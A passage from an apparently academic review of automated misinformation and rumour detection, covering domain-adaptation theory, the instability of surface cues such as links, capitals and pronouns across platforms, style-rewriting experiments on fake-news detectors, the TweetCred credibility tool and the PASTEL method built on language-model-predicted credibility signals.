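Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. For a classifier h trained on a source platform S and applied to a target platform T,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source. The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the posts are, ignoring their labels. To find it, take any two classifiers of the type in use and compare how often they disagree on each platform. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any such pair produces. Finally, λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the single classifier for which that sum is lowest. (The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

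Suppose the only classifiers available for platforms A and B are "link means true", "link means false", "everything is true" and "everything is false". Links appear in 45% of posts on A and 30% on B, so the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs between the platforms by at most 0.15, which is half of d. The rule with the lowest combined error is "link means true", with errors of 0.35 on A and 0.60 on B, so λ = 0.95. The bound on the target error is then 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.95 = 1.45, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1.

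The bound is useful only when λ is small, meaning that some classifier does well on both platforms. Researchers can estimate d from unlabelled posts, but they need labels from both platforms to estimate λ, and anyone with plenty of labels from the target could retrain on those instead. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. They find this reasonable for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, which depend on general properties of language, but no such property ties a link or a question mark to the truth of a claim.

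Making two platforms look alike is not enough either. If links appeared in 30% of true posts and 60% of false ones on B, they would appear in 45% of posts on both platforms. The divergence would be zero, and the rule from A would be wrong 65% of the time. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a more striking case, because a perfect rule exists at the start:

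1. Source cases are numbers between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target cases are numbers between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive.
2. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors on either set.
3. A transformation adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers, so that both sets run from 0 to 1 and look identical.
4. Numbers above ½ are now positive in the source and negative in the target. Any rule that is right about a number in one set is wrong about it in the other.

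After the transformation, any reduction in error on the source platform increases error on the target platform. Domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to remove information about where a post came from, could have the same result. Zhao and colleagues also prove that when the share of positive cases differs between two platforms, a network that makes their posts indistinguishable will have some error on at least one of them.

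### Links, spam and moderation

On Twitter, readers tended to find topics more credible when they had more links, but spammers also need links. O'Donovan and colleagues give an example of spam that promises thousands of dollars a month for working from home and has both a question mark and a link. One of their examples of a credible tweet, about a conference talk, has neither.

Moderators can reverse what a cue indicates even if nobody writes differently. Suppose that 100 true and 100 false posts arrive on a forum, and that 30 of the true posts and 60 of the false ones, mostly spam, have links, so a link is a sign of falsehood. The moderators then delete 50 of the false posts with links. Of the 50 false posts that remain, 10 have links (20%), compared with 30% of the true posts, so a link is now a sign of truth. A forum that stops new members from posting links could produce a similar effect.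 In either case, a classifier trained on posts as they arrive might fail on the posts that remain after moderation.

If a platform shows posts with links to fewer people, authors who want an audience have a reason to put the link in a reply or on their profile instead. A program that reads only the post would then count zero links, even though the author cited a source.

The websites that posts cite do not transfer well as a credibility signal either. Toloşi, Tagarev and Georgiev (2016), in *An Analysis of Event-Agnostic Features for Rumour Classification in Twitter*, studied tweets about nine news events from the PHEME collection. They scored tweets about one event using estimates of how often each cited website appeared in rumours about the other events. The AUC was 0.70 for rumours that Vladimir Putin had gone missing but 0.36 for the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, where sites associated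 with rumours elsewhere appeared more in the non-rumours. The weighted average over seven events was 0.50, which is chance level.

Published ratings of websites only partly solve this problem, because they favour well-known sites in English. The tweets cited 47 sites with German (.de) addresses, but the rumour-tracking site Emergent covered only two German sites and the rating service NewsTrust only one.

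### Length limits

*How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (Baldwin, Cook and colleagues, 2013) uses the same tools to measure texts from several platforms and compares them with the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly edited texts. It counts a word as out-of-vocabulary if it is missing from the dictionary of the spelling checker GNU Aspell.

| Source | Words per text | Words per sentence | OOV words |
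|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, September 2011 | 12 | 9.2 | 24.6% |
| YouTube comments | 16 | 10.5 | 19.8% |
| Forum posts | 23 | 14.2 | 18.1% |
| Blog posts | 148 | 18.5 | 20.6% |
| Wikipedia articles | 281 | 21.9 | 19.0% |
| British National Corpus | 31,609 | 19.8 | 16.9% |

Twitter allowed 140 characters at the time and YouTube comments 500, while blogs generally had no limit. Suppose a classifier trained on tweets adds 0.05 to a post's credibility score for every word (an invented weight). This has little effect among tweets, because most differ in length by only a few words. But the classifier would rate almost every blog post as credible, because the average blog post is 136 words longer than the average tweet. The extra words add 6.8 to the score, which raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%.

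*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that a model can't be adapted from one set of data to another unless the two overlap or some further assumption is made. For example, a collection of tweets can't show whether a 300-word post is more credible than a 150-word one, because it contains no posts that long.

### Question marks and capitals

On a question-and-answer forum, the person who starts a thread is expected to ask a question, so a question mark in the opening post doesn't express doubt about a rumour. In the replies, a program that counts question marks treats advice ("Did you try the ministry's website?") the same as a challenge ("Are you sure?"). This may be one reason the surface features helped so little on Qatar Living, although nobody has tested it.

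O'Donovan and colleagues found that tweets exchanged between two users had more exclamation marks than ordinary tweets but fewer question marks, which would be surprising if question marks were mainly a sign of conversation. In Toloşi and colleagues' data, 37% of non-rumours and 32% of rumours contained a question mark, an exclamation mark or a string of dots.

Capitals are a clearer case of a cue with two meanings. Weerkamp and de Rijke treated words in all capitals as shouting and counted them against a blog post. In the tweets about breaking news, the most frequent capitalised words were "BREAKING", "UPDATE" and "AFP", the name of a news agency. At least one such word appeared in 40% of rumours and 22% of non-rumours. This fits the blog rule, but for a different reason. The people tweeting were probably using capitals to label fresh news, which is less likely to have been confirmed.

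### Pronouns, language and culture

Pronoun use depends on the medium. *Dude, srsly?* (Hu, Talamadupula and Kambhampati, 2013) compared Twitter with text messages, online chat, email, blogs, magazines and newspapers. Twitter users often used both first- and third-person pronouns, while writers in other media tended to stick to one type. A third-person pronoun could therefore be routine on one site and unusual on another, even in posts that make the same claim.

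The meaning of a cue also depends on the language. The English sentence "I think they closed the bridge" has two personal pronouns. The Spanish "Creo que cerraron el puente" has none, because the verb endings show who thinks and who closed it. A classifier that has learned from English topics to associate pronouns with doubt would rate the Spanish sentence as less doubtful. Translating the word list does not help, since Spanish speakers often add "yo" ("I") for emphasis or contrast, which is not usually why English speakers use "I".

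Research on lying offers the clearest reason to count pronouns, but its results differ between groups. *On lying and being lied to* analysed 242 transcripts of text conversations and found that liars referred to themselves less and to others more. In *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017) asked 320 people of Black African, South Asian, White European and White British ethnicity for true and invented statements about their experiences or opinions. Western liars used "I" less than truth-tellers did, according to Lancaster University (2017), but across the four groups the change when lying ranged from fewer first-person pronouns to more. Giving "I" the same weight in every group would therefore count some groups' signs of lying as signs of honesty.

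All four groups used more positive and less negative emotional language when they lied, whereas Newman and colleagues found more negative emotion words in lies. If culture can reverse a cue among people doing the same task, we should not expect that cue to be stable across whole platforms.

### Whose vocabulary

Wikipedia has a higher OOV rate than forum posts in the table above, although its articles are edited much more, so the rates do not rank the sources by quality. Most of the OOV words in Wikipedia and the British National Corpus are names. When Baldwin and colleagues replaced common slang and misspellings with standard forms, such as "ur" with "your", the rate fell from 24.6% to 22.5% on Twitter but only from 19.0% to 18.8% on Wikipedia. A high OOV rate can therefore reflect informal spelling in one community and detailed reporting that names many people and places in another.

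How the text is prepared affects the OOV rate more than slang does. Removing hashtags, user mentions and links that were not part of a sentence cut Twitter's rate by about a third, from roughly 37%. Language matters even more, since a tweet in Indonesian scores high against an English word list mostly because it is in Indonesian. Baldwin and colleagues' language identifier classed only 41% of the tweets from September 2011 as English, compared with 91% of the forum posts, though their way of collecting forum posts favoured English.

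Word lists also go out of date. Google released the word2vec vocabulary used in the Qatar Living study in 2013, so it can't contain "COVID-19". A careful post about the disease in 2020 would have had more out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words than an equally careful one about influenza. The effect would be strongest for new events, which is when people most need help judging rumours.

The classifier is most likely to underrate posts by people whose English differs from that of the reference texts. A Nigerian might write "wahala" for trouble, and someone writing in a second language might misspell a word or borrow one from their first. If each OOV word subtracts 0.5, as in the bridge example, three such words lower a score of 1.0 to −0.5 and the probability from 73% to 38%. The post may make the same claim as a newspaper article in standard English. Retraining does not necessarily remove the bias,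 because if the labels come from readers who distrust unfamiliar English, the classifier will learn to give it lower scores.

Checking for this would require comparing the classifier's error rates between groups of writers, especially how often it rejects each group's true posts. A large difference may not show up in a single accuracy figure if one group wrote few of the test posts.

### False cues from data collection

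Some cues exist only because researchers were more likely to collect some kinds of posts than others. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this uneven collection sample selection bias.

Suppose exclamation marks are equally common in rumours and non-rumours about any one event, but more common in posts about some events than others.

| | Posts | Rumours | Posts with an exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
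| Flood | 1,000 | 200 | 30% of rumours, 30% of non-rumours |
| Concert | 1,000 | 800 | 60% of rumours, 60% of non-rumours |
| Both together | 2,000 | 1,000 | 54% of rumours, 36% of non-rumours |

A classifier trained on the combined posts would learn to treat exclamation marks as a sign of rumour, when they actually identify posts about the concert. Cross-validation on randomly divided posts would make this rule look reliable, because posts about the concert would appear in both the training and test sets.

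The share of tweets that are rumours varies widely between events in Toloşi and colleagues' data. Rumours make up 474 of 2,169 tweets about the attack on Charlie Hebdo (22%), 475 of 901 about a shooting in Ottawa (53%), and 237 of 241 about a supposed Prince concert in Toronto (98%). The Prince tweets were also among the shortest and the most likely to contain a question mark, an exclamation mark or dots. Because nearly all of them are rumours, leaving them out would make the overall difference in punctuation between rumours and other tweets larger.

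Some of the linked websites are probably false cues of this kind. Toloşi and colleagues list globalnews.ca among the sites that appeared mostly in rumours. It belongs to a Canadian broadcaster, and the two Canadian events had a far higher share of rumours than the rest of the collection (31%). The site's link to rumours may depend more on where the events happened than on the broadcaster's reliability. This would also explain why website scores were no better than chance on new events.

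The way researchers collect posts can also create cues. When O'Donovan and colleagues followed reposts of tweets about Libya, tweets from long chains were longer than others, and half of them contained a link. If a researcher takes false posts from a list of viral rumours and true posts from an ordinary news feed, links and length may separate the two only because the false posts had to be popular to get on the list. Dates cause the same problem. Twitter doubled its limit to 280 characters in 2017, so if most of the false tweets are older than that and most of the true ones are newer, length will seem to predict truth. The classifier that used only the first digits of a tweet's ID, which depend on its date, shows how well date alone can predict a tweet's label.

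Even the measured share of misinformation depends on which keywords are used to find posts. For the 2025 data from six platforms, fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language, and about half were ambiguous or related to misinformation. Allowing for the choice of keywords widened the 95% interval for TikTok from 18–23% to 13–26%. Only LinkedIn supplied random samples, so its figure of 1.3% is not strictly comparable with the others.

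Researchers can reduce these problems by collecting true and false posts about the same events, from the same period and by the same method. They can also hold out whole events for testing, as Toloşi and colleagues did. The decision tree in that study used author details, linked websites and text style, and averaged an AUC of 0.65 on events excluded from its training data.

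## Experiments that change the style of a post and keep its claim

In collected posts, style varies along with topic, author and date. To test style alone, a researcher rewrites a post to make the same claim in different words, then runs the classifier again. The claim is as true or false as before, so any change in the verdict comes from the wording. Deleting the question marks from the bridge post in the first section was a small test of this kind.

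The opposite experiment changes the claim and keeps the style, for example by replacing "6 months maximum" with "9 months maximum" in the answer about Qatari visas. A classifier that uses only features such as links, pronouns and length will give both answers the same score.

(A verdict that survives rewriting doesn't prove that the classifier detects truth. It may depend on the topic or on a name, which rewriting usually leaves in place.)

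### False claims in an unchanged style

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, changed the claims in New York Times articles by reversing a few statements in each. They deleted "not" or "no" in some places and inserted the same number of negations elsewhere, where a language model rated them plausible. They then trained a detector called Grover to separate the altered articles from the originals. It was 53% accurate with two changes per article, barely better than guessing, and 65% accurate with six or ten.

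Some of the "false" articles may not have been false. Human judges accepted 41% of the articles with two changes, and the researchers found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of those. So roughly one altered article in six (0.41 × 0.40) may have meant much the same as the original, which makes the detector look a little worse than it was.

In a second test, Grover's text generator wrote short answers to questions about CNN articles, and the researchers checked whether each answer was true. The detector separated true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 51%. Length explains some of this accuracy, because an answer counted as false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. The detector's accuracy rose to 83% when the researchers replaced the true machine-written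 answers with human-written ones, so it was better at identifying who had written an answer than whether the answer was right.

Schuster and colleagues argue that people write differently when they lie, whereas a language model writes in the same style whatever its user intends. A newer paper, *Beyond Belief* (2026), complicates this. It compared neutral text from two models with misinformation that the same models were prompted to write on the same topics. The misinformation contained vague phrases such as "some experts" and "in recent months" about once or twice per paragraph, while the neutral text had none. The misinformation also tended to use shorter words.

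Both findings can be right. In the 2019 test, the generator received the same kind of prompt for true and false answers, so the answers differed only in their facts. The vague phrases show that somebody asked for misinformation, and a model that repeats a false claim by mistake would not have received such a request.

### The same claims in a new style

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite true articles in the style of the tabloid National Enquirer and false ones in the style of CNN. All 13 fake news detectors they tested did worse on the rewritten articles. The largest drop in F1 was 38 points, for the language model LLaMA2-13B, which had not been trained for the task. Its score fell to 33, about what it would get by giving every article the same label.

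Wu and colleagues then built a detector meant to ignore style. They trained the language model RoBERTa on three versions of each article: the original, one in a sober tone and one in a sensational tone. The training penalises the detector when its predictions for the three versions differ. The table compares its F1 scores, out of 100, with those of ordinary RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Ordinary, original articles | Ordinary, restyled | Varied styles, original articles | Varied styles, restyled |
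|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

The effect of restyling was large on LUN but small on GossipCop. LUN's false class consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a distinctive style, so a detector trained on it is more likely to learn style. The gain on restyled PolitiFact articles was only about four of the 90 test articles.

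The rewritten training articles account for nearly all of the recovery. Without them, the new detector scored 53.3 on restyled LUN articles, about the same as ordinary RoBERTa. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the restyled test articles, so part of the recovery may be specific to that model's writing.

A related approach seems to help with short videos. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) trains a detector on neutral, formal and sensational versions of each caption. Removing those versions lowered the detector's performance on two datasets.

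### Whether the claim survives

These experiments depend on rewriting a post without changing its claim, which is difficult to guarantee. Wu and colleagues include an article about photographs of a politician's daughter smoking marijuana. In the "objective" version, the photographs show her "allegedly" smoking it, which changes the tone but also weakens the claim.

To check their rewrites, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether each article's central claim followed from the other version, and it answered yes for 86–89% of the pairs. If the restyled test articles failed this check at the same rate, and each failure turned a correct answer from the detector into a wrong one, changed claims could explain a drop of up to about 14 points. That would be enough to explain the whole drop on GossipCop and PolitiFact, but only half of the drop on LUN.

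A high automatic similarity score doesn't prove that a rewrite kept the original claim. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found paraphrases that scored as very similar to the original but expressed a different sentiment. Many researchers assume that the original's real-or-fake label still applies after rewriting. For example, *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rewrite articles with joy, anger, sadness or happiness, and gives each version the original's label.

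### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Truth over Tricks* tested how readily detectors learn style when it predicts the label. The researchers used Llama 3 to rewrite the items in 16 datasets, including the Twitter collections PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16. In the training data, true and false items differed in a feature such as formal or informal tone, and in the test data the researchers swapped the two styles. The language model DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80% to 7%, so far below 50% that it must have been sorting posts almost entirely by tone.

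This shows how easily a detector learns a style cue that researchers planted, but not how much it depends on style in ordinary data. Paraphrasing all the texts before training and testing only partly fixed the problem, bringing DeBERTa back to 53%.

In the same tests, the accuracy of Mistral and Llama 3, two language models not trained for the task, changed by at most six percentage points. *Truth over Tricks* interprets this as robustness, but their accuracy was only 54–59% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

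Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models on the restyled articles from the 2023 study and found them much less robust. The models were 59–89% accurate on the originals and 31–41% accurate on the most damaging set of rewrites. On LUN, they still gave their own answers an average probability near 0.95, so a moderator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would have missed most of these errors.

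Singh and colleagues also compared different tones. Neutral and objective versions barely reduced accuracy, while sensational and emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The researchers suggest that a sensational tone makes every article look fake. If so, these models are more likely to flag a true report in a sensational style as fake than a false report in a neutral one. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, and its sensational articles may be unusually alike. The researchers also acknowledge that without testing the models on another task, such as identifying the topic, they can't rule out that sensational rewrites make the models less accurate in general.

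Larger models seem to depend less on style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models that were among the strongest early that year. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 21% of true celebrity stories fake, compared with 12% of true hard news stories. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors with either kind of story.

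To test whether style caused the gap, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true celebrity stories as hard news. If the gossipy style had led the models to label true stories fake, they should have labeled fewer of the rewrites fake. GPT-5.2 labeled 16 of the rewrites fake, up from 11 of the originals. DeepSeek labeled five fake in each version, but they were not the same five stories.

The sample is small, and some of these changes are probably noise. When Lai reran DeepSeek with the same text and prompt on 249 true stories it had called fake, its verdict changed on 94. GPT-5.2's seven new errors and two corrections could also easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a sober style helps, but it can't rule out a modest effect. The models' explanations suggest that the subject is one cause, since they often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. The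 models may also have seen some of these stories during training and recognised them in any style.

### What machine writing does to each cue

People now use language models to write or correct their posts, which changes their style outside any experiment. The models should remove most misspellings, so "colapsed" and "anwered" would no longer add to a post's count of out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words. This is a prediction based on how the models write. Names would still add to the count. If false posts say "local officials" where a true report names the officials, the true report could have more OOV words than the false posts.

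*When Detection Fails* (2025) compared social media text by language models and by people on other cues. Without extra training, the models rarely included links or mentions of other users, and they used more hashtags, first-person pronouns and contractions than people did. Extra training reduced nearly all these differences. In the 2013 Twitter study, readers tended to doubt topics with few links and many first-person pronouns, so a classifier that weighted those cues the same way would rate many machine-written posts as less credible, whether or not they were true.

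A user can add a link to any post, and a count of links doesn't record what the linked pages say. If a post claims that a bridge has collapsed, a link to the council's page about road repairs counts the same whether or not that page mentions the collapse.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific texts had more commas and fewer brackets after a language model revised them. The models also often removed references, and dates were less common in the revised texts. If the same happens to posts, polishing could remove the details a reader needs to check a true claim.

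Comparisons of human-made and AI-generated misinformation are harder to interpret. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that 72% of misleading posts without AI-generated content were negative in sentiment, a higher share than among those with it. But AI-generated posts were also 1.25 times as likely to include images or other media, and the sentiment ratings took the media into account, so the difference in sentiment may have little to do with wording.

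It is also unclear whether machine-written or human-written misinformation is easier to detect. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) reports that machine-written misinformation can be harder for both people and detectors to recognise than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. On celebrity news, the detectors caught at least 98% of machine-written false articles but only 56–78% of human-written ones, probably because every machine-written article in the training data was false.

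### True text that a machine has polished

That training data also led the detectors to misclassify true articles. When Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true news, the detectors labelled only 24–60% of the paraphrases as true. The detectors had learned to associate machine writing with falsehood, and most of the style features the researchers measured differed between human-written and machine-written articles.

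Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data to correct the bias raised the figure to 88–97%. In nearly every case, it also improved the detection of false articles written by people.

Das and Dodge found much smaller effects when they paraphrased both true and false items about COVID-19. The F1 score of a BERT detector fell from 0.93 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. These scores combine the two classes, so they don't show how many true items the detector wrongly flagged. On a second dataset, with six grades of truth, paraphrasing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. This is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing, because the detectors were right only about a quarter of the time even on the original texts.

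### When style still helps

Style does not seem essential for detecting false articles, even when their authors have not disguised it. Ordinary RoBERTa scored between 74 and 87 on the unaltered articles, but the detector that Wu and colleagues trained to ignore style did slightly better on two datasets and much better on the third. It also had more text to learn from, which may have hidden a small loss from ignoring style. One could still argue that detectors can use style because most authors never disguise it. The best support for this argument is still the comparison of Jayson Blair's invented and genuine stories that Srba and colleagues describe, but it covers only one reporter.

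The evidence that style can identify a known source is stronger. Schuster and colleagues tested Grover on human-written articles to which another language model had added a single sentence. Grover was 37% accurate at separating these from fully human articles before it was given examples of that model's output, and 95% accurate afterwards. Lai cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues that fits this pattern. Style distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but false from true news with an F1 of only 0.46.

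Recognising a source by its style is useful if the source has a record of posting hoaxes and keeps that style when it opens a new account. It becomes less useful as more people write with the same few language models, because a hoaxer and an honest reporter may then have the same style, as Schuster and colleagues point out.

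## Credibility tools and signals read by language models

Researchers tested nearly all the classifiers described so far on stored posts, without showing the results to people as they read. TweetCred, an exception, put a credibility score next to each tweet in its users' timelines.

### How TweetCred scored tweets

TweetCred was a Chrome extension launched in April 2014. When a user opened Twitter, the extension sent the IDs of the tweets on the screen to a server. The server fetched each tweet, computed its 45 features and returned a score from 1 (low credibility) to 7 (high). Gupta and colleagues had first tried a five-point scale on ten students, who found the gap between 2 and 4 too small.

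The training labels came from crowd workers in the United States, who judged about 500 tweets from each of six events in 2013, including the Boston Marathon bombing and Typhoon Haiyan. Three workers judged each tweet. They rated 45% of the tweets informative and called 13% of those "definitely incredible". Gupta and colleagues graded the tweets much as in the earlier ranking study, from 5 for informative tweets that seemed definitely credible down to 1 for unrelated ones, so a rumour that workers disbelieved again scored higher than a harmless comment.

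The ranking method, SVM-rank, turns the graded tweets into pairs. It fits weights w so that w·xᵢ > w·xⱼ for each pair in which tweet i has the higher grade, allowing some violations when no weights satisfy every pair. The weighted totals give an order rather than a probability. The server converted them to the seven-point scale using their distribution in the training data, so a score of 5 does not mean a five-in-seven chance that the tweet is true.

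SVM-rank was the worst of four methods at choosing the top 25 tweets, with a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for the best. Gupta and colleagues chose it because it trained in about ten seconds and they planned to retrain it on users' feedback.

Gupta (2015), in *Designing and Evaluating Techniques to Mitigate Misinformation Spread on Microblogging Web Services*, also trained the ranker on tweets from 2011 and tested it on tweets from 2013. NDCG for the top 100 was 0.38, compared with 0.72 when the ranker was trained on 2013 tweets. For the top 25, it was only slightly lower than with 2013 training. Six of the ten most useful features, including length and links, were the same in both years. Gupta suggests that people had changed how they used Twitter, but different annotators had also labelled the two sets.

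### What users' agreement measures

In its first three months, TweetCred had 1,127 users and computed about 5.4 million scores. It returned 82% of them within six seconds and 99% within ten. By the end of March 2015, it had received 14.2 million requests from 1,808 users.

Users could click to agree or disagree with a score, and those who disagreed could enter their own. They did this for 1,273 tweets in the first three months, about one score in 4,300. They agreed with 40% of the scores, wanted 49% to be higher and wanted 11% to be lower. (Gupta's thesis gives identical percentages for 1,654 tweets, so it seems that nobody recalculated them.)

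Gupta and colleagues also report that 63% of the responses were within two points of TweetCred's score. This is a lenient test on a seven-point scale, because two unrelated scores, each spread evenly from 1 to 7, would be that close 59% of the time (29 of the 49 possible pairs). The 40% rate of exact agreement is well above the 14% expected from unrelated scores, but users had already seen TweetCred's score and could accept it with one click.

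Users compared the score with their own beliefs and nobody checked the claims, so agreement would not measure accuracy even if every user had responded. Someone who trusted the Associated Press would probably have accepted a high score for the false tweet about explosions at the White House, sent from its hacked account, and objected to a low one. The 40% agreement rate may also be lower than the rate among all users, since Gupta and colleagues suggest that people respond mainly when a score surprises them.

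Many users complained that the scores were too low. "People who I follow, who I know are credible, get a low rating", one wrote. The training data probably explains part of this, since tweets that were not about a crisis got the lowest grade, and most tweets in an ordinary timeline are not. Tweets about three crises during the trial scored higher than a random sample. A low score could therefore simply mean that a tweet was not about a crisis. Another user asked what a 3, 4 or 5 meant for an opinion or a joke.

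Users seem to have liked the tool anyway. In a survey of 67 users, 81% said they might use it in their daily life.

### What became of TweetCred

On the blog iRevolutions, one of TweetCred's developers hoped it would help Twitter users correct rumours faster and considered building it into a disaster-response platform. A November 2015 seminar notice from UMBC (2015), the American university where Gupta then worked, described the plug-in in the past tense.

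The store page for Gupta and colleagues' extension lists 119 users and a last update on 8 October 2015. An earlier copy of the page listed 216 users. The extension needs a server to produce scores, and the page does not show whether that server still works. In March 2021, a user of a similar extension, *Cred Finder*, reported on its Chrome Web Store page that it no longer worked because its website was out of service.

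### From counted features to named signals

A program that counts links and pronouns can't detect that an article cites no expert, or that "demonic" is an alarming word to use about a medicine. People can easily name such signals, but until recently, detecting each one required a separate classifier and its own labelled examples. Those examples were scarce, since the only dataset with labels for many signals contained 40 articles. A large language model can instead detect a signal by answering a question about the text.

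Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, built a method called PASTEL on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The researchers choose 19 signals, mostly from the Credible Web Community Group's list, and turn each into a question. They define every signal so that its presence counts against the article, such as "lacks citations of experts" or "uses polarising terms".
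2. A language model with 70 billion parameters, a version of LLaMa2, reads the title and text and answers yes, no or unsure. It gets each question in a separate prompt, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. A second program estimates how much weight each signal deserves from the pattern of answers across many articles. It never sees which articles are true.
4. The program combines the weighted answers into a verdict of misinformation or not.

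Two of the signals are familiar surface features phrased as questions. "Informal tone" covers capitals and repeated question or exclamation marks, and the other signal covers spelling and grammar.

### Weights without truth labels

The third step is called weak supervision. A simplified case with three signals shows how it can work. Suppose that their errors are independent and equally common for true and false articles. If signals i and j are right with probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

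P(agree) = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

Now write cᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1 and mᵢⱼ for 2P(agree) − 1. The equation becomes mᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ, and therefore

c₁² = m₁₂m₁₃ / m₂₃

Suppose that signals 1 and 2 agree on 74% of articles, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then the three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁ is 0.8 and signal 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for signal 2 and 70% for signal 3. The calculation assumes that the signals do better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement. PASTEL's program also allows for "unsure" answers and correlated signals, but it too works from the answers alone.

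The method finds whatever the signals have in common, which may not be truth. If the signals agree because some articles are written like tabloid gossip, the 90% measures how well signal 1 detects gossip. Only a comparison with fact-checks can show whether the verdicts are accurate.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Leite and colleagues tested PASTEL on four datasets of news articles, two about politics and two about entertainment. PASTEL had an average macro F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.57 when the same language model answered a single direct question about whether the article contained misinformation. RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled articles, reached 0.89.

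They then trained on one dataset and tested on another. For PASTEL, they estimated only the weights during training. The table averages the published scores for each type of transfer between datasets.

| Training and test data | RoBERTa | PASTEL |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Different datasets, both about entertainment | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Different datasets, both about politics | 0.47 | 0.72 |
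| Trained on entertainment, tested on politics | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Trained on politics, tested on entertainment | 0.29 | 0.74 |

RoBERTa did best when it was trained on labelled articles from the dataset it was tested on. Like the fine-tuned classifiers discussed earlier, it did badly on most other datasets. After training on politics, it scored no better on entertainment than a rule that gives every article the same label. PASTEL's scores hardly changed when its weights came from another dataset, which is an advantage for anyone without labels. However, less of PASTEL depended on the training dataset, because the language model answered the questions in the same way whichever dataset supplied the weights.

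The model may have answered some of the questions from memory. One signal is whether other reputable outlets have failed to report the story, which the article's text can't show, and the model had no search results to consult. Its training data may have included some of these stories, or reports about them. The wording of the questions could also matter, since Lai notes that language models' credibility judgements are highly sensitive to how the task is posed.

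PASTEL missed 33% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the true ones, averaged over the four datasets. On GossipCop, where only 22% of the articles are false, the published error rates imply that nearly half of the flagged articles were true. The false articles it caught had 7.6 signals on average, while those it missed had 0.9. PASTEL is therefore likely to miss a false story that cites sources and avoids emotional language.

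### Which signals helped where

All 19 signals were more common in false articles than in true ones when averaged over the datasets. Twelve of them had a statistically significant association with veracity in every dataset.

| Where the association was significant | Signals |
|---|---|
| All four datasets | No documents cited; title misleading about the content; no evidence; sensationalism; no experts cited; not reported elsewhere; emotional language; clickbait; low-credibility sources; poor spelling; explicitly unverified claims; incivility |
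| Both entertainment datasets, but not both political ones | Claims about cause or correlation; personal perspective; informal tone |
| Both political datasets, but not both entertainment ones | Polarising language; bias |
| One dataset in each domain | Impoliteness |
| One entertainment dataset only | Call to action |

The first six had the strongest associations. Repeated punctuation and capitals, which make up "informal tone", were less consistent than missing citations.

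An association does not guarantee that a signal improves the verdict. When Leite and colleagues removed one signal at a time, the average score fell most, by 1.1%, without the signal for missing document citations. The signals for spelling and misleading titles helped mainly in politics, while the signal for missing expert citations helped slightly in entertainment. Removing the signal for missing evidence raised the average score by 0.4%, perhaps because the citation signals already covered it. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise.

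### The same questions on Telegram

The articles averaged between 178 and 2,605 tokens, depending on the dataset. Many of the questions make less sense for a short post, which usually has no title and cites no expert. For example, Qatar Living has a true and a false answer about visas, both short, and neither cites evidence, documents or experts.

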